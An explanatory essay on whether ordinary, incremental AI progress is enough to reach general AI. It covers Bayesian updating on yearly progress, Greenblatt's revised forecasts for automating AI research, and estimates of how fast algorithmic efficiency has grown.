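# What ordinary, incremental AI progress implies for the likelihood of general AI

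## What counts as ordinary progress, and why it bears on general AI

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people. Most current attempts to build it start from large language models. These are neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until the program predicts text well, and later rounds improve how well it answers questions and completes tasks. Each generation of models has done more than the one before, but most of the work that produces them looks routine. Engineers buy more chips, clean the data, fix what went wrong in the last training run and train again. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of work is enough to reach general AI or whether a new idea is also needed.

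They also disagree about what would count as AGI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The company called its GPT-5 model a significant step towards AGI, but the University of Edinburgh's article *GPT-5* quotes this definition and finds the company's reasons unspectacular. The software engineer Steve Newman uses a stricter definition in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, where AGI must be able to replace humans cost-effectively at more than 95% of economic activity, including any jobs that do not exist yet.

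AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* scores AI models as a percentage, with well-educated humans as the standard. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gets 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, gets 57%. The main improvements were support for images and audio, a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better mathematics. None of these sounds like a discovery about the nature of intelligence. The remaining 43 points may be harder to gain, though, since developers may have gained the easy ones first.

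### The ingredients

Ordinary progress, also called mundane or incremental progress, is improvement by known methods: more computing power, better data, engineering, tuning and small algorithmic changes. In current language models it has six main ingredients.

- Computing power: a developer trains a model of much the same design on more chips. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works at that AI safety organisation, cites an estimate that the computing power behind frontier training runs grows 4.5-fold a year.
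- Data: a team throws out badly written web pages and pays specialists to write worked answers in fields where the model is weak. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really this.
- Training recipes: somebody finds a better optimiser (the rule that turns errors into corrections) or a better way of cutting text into units, and the same chips then yield a better model.
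- Reinforcement learning: a model attempts thousands of programming problems, a program tests each attempt, and training makes the successful ways of working more likely. With automatic checking of this sort, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.
- Longer reasoning at the time of use: the model writes out pages of working before it answers, or makes a thousand attempts from which a program keeps the best.
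- Tools and scaffolding: software around the model runs the code that the model writes and hands back the error messages.

Incremental progress is not easy. A commenter on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* points out that tricks that help small models often fail on large ones, and that two improvements that each work alone can be incompatible in the same system. Choosing which to use takes judgement, and a wrong choice can waste a very expensive training run.

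A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that makes possible what more effort on existing methods would not have achieved, or not at an affordable cost. Little AI research consists of looking for such ideas, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he describes most of it as unglamorous "meat and potatoes" engineering. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) concludes that the pieces are in place for automating the engineering side of producing today's AI systems. He is more tentative about creativity, which he expects models to acquire if scaling trends continue.

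That matters a good deal for how fast ordinary progress can go, but less for whether ordinary progress is enough, because a field could spend 99% of its time on engineering and still depend completely on ideas from the other 1%.

### Christiano's "prosaic" AGI

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), coined the term "prosaic AGI" for an AGI that could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He believed researchers could already write a program that might reach superhuman performance, given enough computing power and enough tuning of its settings. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely way to train it.

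He claimed only that the chance of people building prosaic AGI was more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think. He added that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given the same cluster of methods a 10–20% chance. If prosaic AGI was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years of 2016, or by some point between 2026 and 2036.

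His aim was to set priorities for alignment research, and he did not claim that the prosaic route was the likeliest one or that it was safe. He thought that nobody would know how to align a system built that way and that building one would not teach them how. He did expect developers to find out which approach worked and to fill in a lot of detail, such as model architectures and optimisation strategies.

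Christiano's category of prosaic AI is therefore wider than ordinary progress. If general AI needed one more network architecture as important as the best past ones, known methods alone would not produce it. It would still be prosaic in his sense, because a new architecture need not bring a new theory of intelligence.

### Enough, informative, fast

Arguments about routine progress tend to conflate three separate questions: whether it is enough to reach general AI, whether seeing it should change anyone's estimate of how likely general AI is, and how fast it will go. Ordinary progress might be enough but take forty years. It might also be impressive but give people almost no reason to change their estimates, if both sides of the argument had expected it.

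Greenblatt's own forecasts show that progress can beat its historical rate and still lead a forecaster to expect full automation of AI research later. He revised them after the release of GPT-5, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His main yardstick was the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. On the tasks of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, the horizon had doubled about every 135 days during 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. He took this as a sign that fairly fast progress would continue rather than level off shortly after GPT-4. But he had thought a much bigger jump plausible, so he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25%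 to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. He also now thought that most scenarios with full automation before 2028 needed a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. This claim concerns speed and leaves open whether known methods would eventually achieve full automation.

Christiano drew a similar line in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. The interviewer asked him to suppose he had just learned that prosaic AI would not be the way to AGI. He answered that his timelines would shift a lot, but that he had no strong view on whether they would become shorter or longer. He said only that it would depend on what exactly he had learned. One possible explanation is that known methods might stall, which would push the date back, or somebody might find a much better method first, which would bring it forward.

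The ordinary-progress hypothesis is that ordinary progress alone will reach general AI. The rival missing-idea hypothesis is that at least one conceptual breakthrough is still needed. Both are about the distance from current methods, because once a breakthrough is published, applying it on a larger scale is ordinary progress. Someone who held the missing-idea view in 2016 could therefore drop it today without having been wrong. Neither hypothesis includes a date for general AI. Both could be false, because a ban or a collapse in funding could stop AI short of general AI even if no idea is missing.

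### Tweak or breakthrough?

All this assumes that one can tell a breakthrough from a tweak, and in practice people classify the same advance differently.

Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The earlier designs that dominated language work processed a passage one word after another. A transformer processes the words in parallel during training and lets each word draw on others directly, which suits modern chips well. Newman treats the transformer as the standard for a breakthrough. In the slow scenario of *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, AI has to wait for further advances of that size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses the transformer together with tokenizers and optimisers, as an efficiency improvement to the core learning algorithm. Christiano's 2016 list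 of details already included architectures, the category the transformer belongs to. The dispute is over whether an idea that saves a great deal of computing power is different in kind from one that saves a little, even if everyone agrees on what a transformer does. Researchers can try to measure how much computing power the transformer saved.

Chain-of-thought reasoning is harder to classify. It began as a prompting technique. Telling a model to write out intermediate steps often produced better answers, with no change to the model. Developers then used reinforcement learning to favour the chains that ended in correct results, which produced the reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Newman counts this as arguably the only major breakthrough in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3, the model that followed o1. Yet writing out steps was already common practice, and Christiano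 had expected reinforcement learning all along. One can even describe the result as a saving in computing power, since a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. That description works less well for the advanced mathematics that earlier models could not do at any size anyone had built.

Another example is the agent loop, a short program that gives a language model a goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the output to the record, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. Any competent programmer could have thought of this, yet it lets a system that could only answer questions about software repair the software itself.

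Greenblatt had this case in mind in a comment under Newman's post, around the start of 2025. He thought that scaling up existing approaches was reasonably likely to produce AI that sped up an AI company's research as much as making its researchers work ten times faster would. He wrote that full automation would probably need "additional qualitatively different components", but he doubted that these would look like much more of a breakthrough than putting a language model in a loop. His view therefore matches neither camp's usual position.

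A further difficulty is that small improvements can have sudden effects. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* acknowledges in a footnote that some apparent breakthroughs may come from incremental progress crossing a threshold nobody had noticed. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single error at any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task less than once in a hundred attempts. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. (This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches its own mistakes, so real cases will be messier.) A user who tried only the first and last of these models would mistake the incremental progress between them for a breakthrough.

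In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman compares AI progress to progress in computer graphics. In the 1980s and 1990s he went to SIGGRAPH, the annual graphics conference, where the main event was a show of films made with the latest techniques. Every year the films added something new, such as shadows, diffuse lighting or the play of light on texture. He would marvel at how real a torchlit adventurer looked, then laugh at the same figure's cartoonish hair a year later, after somebody had worked out how to simulate moving hair. His main point is that viewers could not tell what was missing until they saw a better picture. He also asks whether the road to AGI will have "aha" moments, or whether people will look back at the end for the key insights and fail to find any. Graphics seems to fit the second possibility, because realism built up through yearly additions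 and it's hard to name a decisive one.

The comparison with graphics is limited because graphics researchers had a clear target. They could compare their images with photographs, and they understood the physics of light. General intelligence has no comparable reference to check against. Each addition in graphics was also a new algorithm that someone had to invent, so the history is evidence for the value of many small ideas more than for that of bigger computers.

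### A working test

It helps to classify an advance by how hard it would have been to do without it, rather than by how exciting it seemed. For a given capability and date, an advance is ordinary if a competent team at the time could have listed it among their next jobs, unsure only about size and settings. It is also ordinary if the older method could have produced the same result with more computing power, in an amount that someone could afford. An advance is a breakthrough if neither condition holds.

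An algorithmic improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which computing power would have to grow to match it. If computing power for training grows 4.5-fold a year, an improvement with a gain of G saves ln G / ln 4.5 years of waiting. A tenfold gain is worth about a year and a half, a thousandfold gain about four and a half years, and a millionfold gain a little over nine. At some point the matching increase in computing power stops being affordable, and people can reasonably disagree about where. Some improvements have no single value of G because they are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with the amount of computing power used. Such an improvement can look minor in a small experiment and like a breakthrough in a large one.

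By this test the agent loop is ordinary, because anyone could have listed the job of letting a model run a command and read the output, even though no amount of computing power lets a bare model do it. The transformer was probably not on many lists in 2016, so whether it counts as ordinary depends on the cost. It is unclear whether reasoning models were on the list. The fair evidence is what researchers had written down before o1 came out, because nearly any idea looks obvious afterwards.

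## How steady progress should change a probability

Another year of better models is evidence for the ordinary-progress hypothesis only if such a year would have been less likely with an idea missing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

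The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other, so probabilities of 50% and 50% give odds of 1, and 75% and 25% give odds of 3. Prior odds are the odds a person holds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

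In this example, which uses invented numbers, a forecaster gives a 50% probability to the hypothesis that ordinary progress is enough to reach general AI and 50% to the hypothesis that an idea is missing. She ignores bans and funding collapses, so one of the two must be true. She thinks a year of on-trend progress has probability 0.9 if ordinary progress is enough and 0.6 if an idea is missing. The second figure is fairly high because known methods could go on improving a system for years without making it general. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a year of on-trend progress would raise her odds that ordinary progress is enough from 1 to 1.5, and her probability from 50% to 60%.

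To turn this into a forecast, she needs the chance of general AI by some date under each hypothesis. Say it is 0.7 by 2035 if ordinary progress is enough, and 0.25 if an idea is missing, since somebody may find the idea in time. Her forecast before the year was 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 47.5%. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 52%. A whole year of good results has moved it by four and a half points. (This keeps the 0.7 and the 0.25 fixed. In practice a fast year might raise both, and the passing of time without general AI would lower them.)

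People who start with very different probabilities will still be far apart after the same year of evidence, even if they agree completely on how strong that evidence is. Someone who gave the ordinary-progress hypothesis a 10% probability moves to 14%, and someone who gave it 90% moves to 93%.

Three such years in a row would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, giving 3.375, or 77%, and would bring the forecast for 2035 to about 60%. This calculation is right only if each year is an independent test. Suppose the forecaster thinks that a missing idea would stop progress either in the coming year, with probability one third, or not until after 2035. The first good year rules out the early stop and raises her probability to 60%. Later good years are equally likely whether or not an idea is missing, so she should stay at 60% however many she sees. If she thinks instead that a missing idea might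 stop progress in any year, with a one-in-three chance each time, every good year multiplies the odds by 1.5 and she reaches 77% after three. A run of good years can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on when the forecaster thinks progress could stop, and few people who cite such a run say when they think that is.

### What a stall should do

If a good year raises the probability, a year that falls short of the trend has to lower it. In the example, the chance of such a year is 0.1 if ordinary progress is enough and 0.4 if an idea is missing. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so a year like this lowers the forecaster's probability that ordinary progress is enough from 50% to 20%, and her forecast of general AI by 2035 from 47.5% to 34%. It would take between three and four independent good years to reverse the drop.

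The fall is three times as large as the rise because she thought a stall was only a third as likely as a good year (25% against 75%). Averaged over both outcomes, her probability stays at 50%: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. In any coherent set of probabilities, the expected value of the posterior must equal the prior, a rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. As a result, according to Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a high chance of weak evidence one way must balance a low chance of strong evidence the other way.

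Yudkowsky uses the witch trials to show how people break the rule. Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of many accused women, noticed that if a woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they concluded that the devil had kept her there. People can make the same mistake about AI. Someone who counts every strong model as a sign that general AI is close, and blames every weak one on a temporary problem at the company that made it, is no longer using evidence. The same is true of a sceptic who takes every weak model as a sign that progress has reached its expected limit and dismisses every strong one as a trick.

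Some stalls should barely change the probability because they are about as likely under either hypothesis, such as a slowdown caused by a factory fire that cut the supply of chips. It helps to say beforehand what would change the estimate, as Vladimir Nesov did in a comment on TsviBT's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He thought it an open question whether the current wave of progress would reach AGI, and wrote that the estimate could start to fall once scaling stopped producing new capabilities, scaling became unaffordable, or a year or two passed without significant breakthroughs.

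### Progress that everyone saw coming

Evidence that was certain to arrive can't change the probability of a hypothesis, because it would have arrived whether or not the hypothesis is true. Nearly certain evidence can change it very little. Bayes' rule implies that observing E multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by at most 1/P(E), where P(E) is the probability given to E beforehand. If a forecaster was 95% sure that next year's models would be on trend, seeing that they are can raise her probability for a hypothesis from 50% to at most 52.6%.

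People often move much further than that. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed why in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. The essay is about the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, but its argument applies to any probability. Carlsmith noticed that many people became more worried each time a company released a better model. That could be reasonable if the improvement surprised them, but if they had expected AI to keep getting better, they should have been that worried already.

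In Carlsmith's example, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Carlsmith worries that they will instead say something like 18%, because GPT-6 is still abstract and they guess that seeing a scary-smart model would only take them to 20%. Then it arrives, just as they expected, and they jump to 50%. Before it arrives, somebody could exploit them by getting them to agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. Once they had seen the model, they would think the ticket was worth $50.

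He gives two examples from his own experience. In early April 2023 he opened a paper in which researchers had put 25 artificial agents into a small town like the one in the game *The Sims*, and he began to take the idea that people live in a simulation more seriously, although a year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see something like this. In 2021 he had published a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. These figures implied only about an 8% risk if such systems were built, and he realised he would be much more frightened than that if he actually saw one. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

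An estimate of the probability of general AI should already reflect the progress one expects. Suppose someone puts general AI by 2035 at 20%, but would say 40% if next year's models were as good as the companies promise, and thinks there is an 80% chance that they will be. Their estimate should already be at least 32% (80% of 40%). Carlsmith also derives that nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability will ever grow x-fold. Someone at 5% should therefore think it at most 50% likely that they will ever reach 10%, and at most 10% likely that they will ever reach 50%.

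The direction of a change can still be predictable. A voter who is 99% sure who won the election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will take them up to 100%. The 1% chance of falling to zero balances this likely small rise. People can even expect to become less confident of something they believe. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers' risk of death is 8% now, and it will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears, even though they will probably live.

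The same applies to sceptics about known methods. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* pointed out that anyone who expects AI to stagnate below AGI should raise their probability of AGI every year that it doesn't stagnate. With the numbers used earlier, someone who gives the ordinary-progress hypothesis 20% should expect a 66% chance of being at 27% a year later. They would be right to start at 20% and right to move to 27%, but not to jump to 60% after a year of progress that they had already thought more likely than not.

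Carlsmith also cautions that a person's later reaction isn't always the better one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. He adds that if an old estimate was simply too low, it is better to say "oops" and change it than to defend it to stay consistent.

### What weakens the evidence

The result in the example depends mostly on the 0.6, the probability of a good year if an idea is missing. Several things raise it towards 0.9, which lowers the ratio towards 1.

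AI companies train towards the benchmarks that outsiders use to measure them. If a company can raise a score by training on thousands of similar problems, the score will probably rise whether or not the model is on the way to general intelligence. If the probability of a good year under the missing-idea hypothesis is 0.85 instead of 0.6, a good year moves the forecaster from 50% to barely 51%. TsviBT, who thinks important ideas are probably still missing, argued in the comments to his post that companies train models on short, clear, measurable tasks, which are also the tasks that people find easiest to check. He compared the resulting impression to that of somebody who sees a search engine for the first time, doesn't know that humans wrote the pages, and thinks the computer has learned overnight to write good poems.

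The comparison is a bit unfair to language models, which do solve problems that have no published answers. But people have often been right to make the weaker claim that success on a task can show that the task needed less general intelligence than had been assumed. Carlsmith accepts this claim too, citing machines that beat humans at chess.

Correlation between tests is another problem. A company that improves its reinforcement learning on code may see higher scores on five programming benchmarks in the same month. Somebody who counted each score as an independent result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would go from 50% to 88%. If one change produced all five, the probability should rise only to about 60%. Forecasters are correlated as well, since so many of them look at the same graph of METR's time horizons. Ten experts who have all shortened their forecasts because of that graph should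 not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. A reader of the GPT-5 post on Redwood Research's blog said that it had made him see how much everybody was relying on METR's data. He thought it was the best available for extrapolation, but it was only one data set and might not imply what people thought it did.

Progress is hardest to interpret when both hypotheses predict it until the lack of the missing idea starts to limit AI. TsviBT expects AI to move gradually from short tasks to long ones, so a lengthening time horizon gives him little reason to abandon his forecast. Thane Ruthenis took a similar view in reply to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). He called the rapid progress "indisputable" but said he was surer than ever that large language models would not scale to AGI, and gave them about a 20% chance of scaling to something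 transformative. But around the same time, a commenter on the GPT-5 post who had thought language models insufficient came to consider it at least possible that enough research effort could make them sufficient.

They can't both have the ratio right, and we can test them by asking what each would have predicted earlier. Nick Tarleton thought that past gains in capability had needed less conceptual progress than the "we need lots of ideas" view seemed to imply, and he told TsviBT that this record should count against it. TsviBT answered that he distrusts lumping all "capabilities" together and reasoning about the total. That is a fair objection to extrapolating from the record, but it doesn't fully answer Tarleton's point about the record itself. If people who held the missing-idea view ten years ago would have given today's systems a low probability, then those systems are strong evidence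 against the view as they held it, and revising the view afterward to accommodate them is not evidence for the revised version.

Observations that would be very unlikely under one hypothesis are therefore useful. When asked for examples, TsviBT named an AI that invents many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, one that does insightful science by itself, and one that matches current language models after training on 300 times less data. He was reluctant to give a list because he expected people to satisfy the wording by some trick. For example, a small model could learn from a large model's internal states, and its makers could then claim that it had needed hardly any data. Even a real 300-fold saving might not support the ordinary-progress hypothesis, because if it came from a new learning algorithm, that algorithm could be the missing idea.

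### Greenblatt after GPT-5

Greenblatt's August 2025 revision is a useful example because he recorded both what he had thought plausible and what happened. Early in the year, he had seen decent arguments for a jump in AI capabilities. He thought that if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and got their largest training runs to work, models might by August complete eight-hour tasks half the time. They might also solve most of SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software bugs) without extra computation at the time of use, and score perhaps 75–80% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

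Several of the companies trained models with much more computing power than GPT-4, but no very large jump followed. Greenblatt noted in his Redwood Research post that a single gain with the release of o3 could account for the year's faster progress on METR's tasks. He cut his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. In odds, that is a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, which means he treated what he had seen as nearly twice as probable without automation by that date as with it. His five-point cut for 2033 implies much weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.82.

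He also set out the steps behind the 15%. Full automation by 2029 would probably require models that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which he considered about 25% likely. After that, he expected automating research engineering to take more than a year without a large breakthrough, and automating the rest of AI research to take perhaps another three to eighteen months. He called it unlikely that both steps would finish in time. If "unlikely" means less than half, the probability of this route is below 12.5%, so some of the 15% has to come from other routes, such as a breakthrough.

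A year of faster-than-usual progress could lower his forecast because he was comparing more than two possibilities. The table shows three ways 2025 might have gone, using invented numbers rather than his.

| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of a steady year without a jump | Probability after | Full automation by start of 2029 | Full automation by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid gains from scaling up | 20% | 0.2 | 8% | 70% | 95% |
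| Long steady growth | 50% | 0.8 | 75% | 15% | 80% |
| Levelling off | 30% | 0.3 | 17% | 2% | 30% |

A year of steady progress lowers the probability of both the top and bottom rows. The overall chance of automation by 2029 falls from 22% to 17%, while the chance by 2050 rises from 68% to 73%. Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case for raising his 2033 figure, since levelling off now looked less likely, but he judged that the lack of a jump in progress outweighed this.

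One reader objected that Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have wanted something cheap to run, or something that wouldn't alarm the public, while it went on developing better systems. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that most of the revision came from the whole year's evidence and that GPT-5 was only the occasion for writing it up. The objection would have had limited force anyway. Even if one good year in six looked bad from outside because a company had held back its best model, a bad-looking year would still lower the forecaster's probability from 50% to 33%, instead of to 20%.

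In 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt moved his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 (effectively the same date as before) back up to a bit under 30%, perhaps 26%. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations. He didn't think this alone meant much, since some models are bound to be larger steps than others, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. He had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take a person months or years, when a program could easily check the result.

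A sceptic would expect progress on exactly these tasks to be misleading, and Greenblatt partly agrees. Companies can easily train models on them, and a model can also write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes. He reported that models' judgement in less clear-cut cases was still poor and improving more slowly. He still took the results as evidence about general ability, because he hadn't expected AI to manage such projects yet. More useful AI also speeds up AI research, but he warned against counting the speed-up twice, because his forecast had already assumed it.

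A fall from 25% to 15% and a return to 26% within about a year may look like indecision. Another commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* worked out how much of this a coherent forecaster can expect. A move from 20% to 30% can be at most two-thirds probable, and a move back at most seven-eighths, so ten full swings of that kind should happen less than 0.5% of the time. By the same method, Greenblatt's single swing could have had a probability of up to about 51%. There is nothing suspicious about it, although he says himself that his numbers aren't stable when he thinks about them further. (Rob Wiblin goes through other forecasters' revisions from the same period in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.)

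The size of the return is easier to question. A commenter on Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 timelines update* calculated that the latest METR trend brought the month-long-task milestone forward by only about six months compared with the GPT-5 post, yet Greenblatt's median date for full automation had moved two years earlier. Greenblatt replied that he had also come to expect faster progress. That can justify the difference, but it means much of the revision rests on his judgement about acceleration rather than the measured trend.

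In April 2026 Greenblatt did what Carlsmith recommends and said in advance what would change his mind. Anthropic had published a fourfold figure for how much its Mythos Preview model raised its employees' productivity. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asked what the figure meant. On one reading, the company would value the model as much as having its technical staff work four times as many hours. He wrote that if this were true, he would radically shorten his timelines. Evidence against it should therefore lengthen them, though only slightly if he thought it unlikely to begin with.

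## What past AI gains were made of

Knowing what produced past AI gains helps in judging how likely another year of good progress would be if general AI still required a missing idea. If the gains came from hundreds of small changes to known methods, more such changes could sustain measured progress for a while, whether or not they lead to general AI. If they came mostly from one or two inventions, progress could stop once developers have exhausted what those inventions can offer.

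Small changes can produce very large gains because they multiply. Suppose a team finds twenty changes that each make its computing budget go 15% further. Adding the percentages would give a fourfold gain. But each change works on a budget that the earlier ones have already stretched, so the total is 1.15^20, or more than sixteenfold. Another twenty would bring it to 268-fold, and nobody would call any of the forty a breakthrough. (Real changes overlap, so the true total will be lower.)

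### Effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method halves the computation needed for a given result, a developer with a thousand chips can do what used to take two thousand, so the method's compute-equivalent gain is 2.

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the growth of effective compute from three trends of the past decade. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold.

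1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year because each factor is uncertain. At that rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billion-fold in ten years.

Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the growth among them is by their logarithms. Algorithms then account for 45% of the growth, spending for 38% and better chips for 17%. More than half of the growth therefore came from buying more and better hardware, which is a very ordinary kind of progress and depends on continued spending.

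Effective compute measures the inputs to AI, though, not the resulting abilities. Genewein and colleagues think that steady exponential growth in effective compute could bring anything from linear to exponential growth in abilities. Some of that growth only makes existing abilities cheaper. They expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year even if spending stops growing, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. That would change the economy a great deal even if AI gained no new abilities.

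### How fast algorithms have improved

The threefold figure for algorithms is the least certain of the three, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is only about 1.7-fold a year, although Genewein and colleagues cite the study, together with a later one, for their threefold rate. If algorithms improved 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would grow about 6.4-fold a year.

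*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate for language models. They collected hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model that related performance to each model's size, training data and date. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of a little under threefold a year and about 22,000-fold over the period. Anson Ho, the first author, has since described problems with the estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter. The 95% confidence interval, recalculated on updated data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The estimate also relies on the clearly false assumption that every company had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower, and Ho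 calls that "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

A newer estimate uses benchmarks instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Models that had taken different tests could then be compared through the tests that other models had in common. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

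where k is the benefit of using more computation with the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four sizes that shared algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six, each year.

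That calculation is very sensitive to k because k is in an exponent. The oldest LLaMA family gives an estimate of about fivefold a year, LLaMA 2 about fourfold, and LLaMA 3.1 about twentyfold. With statistical error, the estimates range from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold. If extra computation does little for a model, better algorithms have to explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best recipes rather than the most capable ones, and got ninefold. They had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale, so they assumed the gains don't.

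A simpler method, comparing the training computation of two models with similar scores, can give badly wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training computation. Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that if this happened every month, efficiency would grow 5^12-fold a year, which is more than 200 million. His own best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold, and he warns that his estimate could easily change.

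Many estimates of algorithmic progress are near threefold a year. Three often-quoted ones have the required computation halving every eight, six and seven and a half months. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, their agreement is a coincidence. Two concern training efficiency, and the other concerns the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models to imitate large ones.

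If methods became ten times more efficient each year, as in the faster estimates, those behind DeepSeek's V3 should be about a million times more efficient than those behind OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet both models are transformers, and their designs look fairly similar. Ho doesn't see how the visible differences could explain a factor of a million.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

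Genewein and colleagues attribute past AI gains largely to the accumulation of many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Their source is a 2023 survey of efficiency techniques by Ding and colleagues. A survey is good evidence that many techniques exist, but finding out how much each one contributed requires comparing them under the same conditions.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a working system with an older version. Their base model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. For each replacement, they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss, a score for how badly it predicts text.

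Most of the changes helped only a little. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalisation before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. The Adam family of optimisers gave a 1.67-fold gain over the older stochastic gradient descent. A better way of encoding the positions of words gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies) gave a 1.17-fold gain. The choice of schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, made less than 5% difference.

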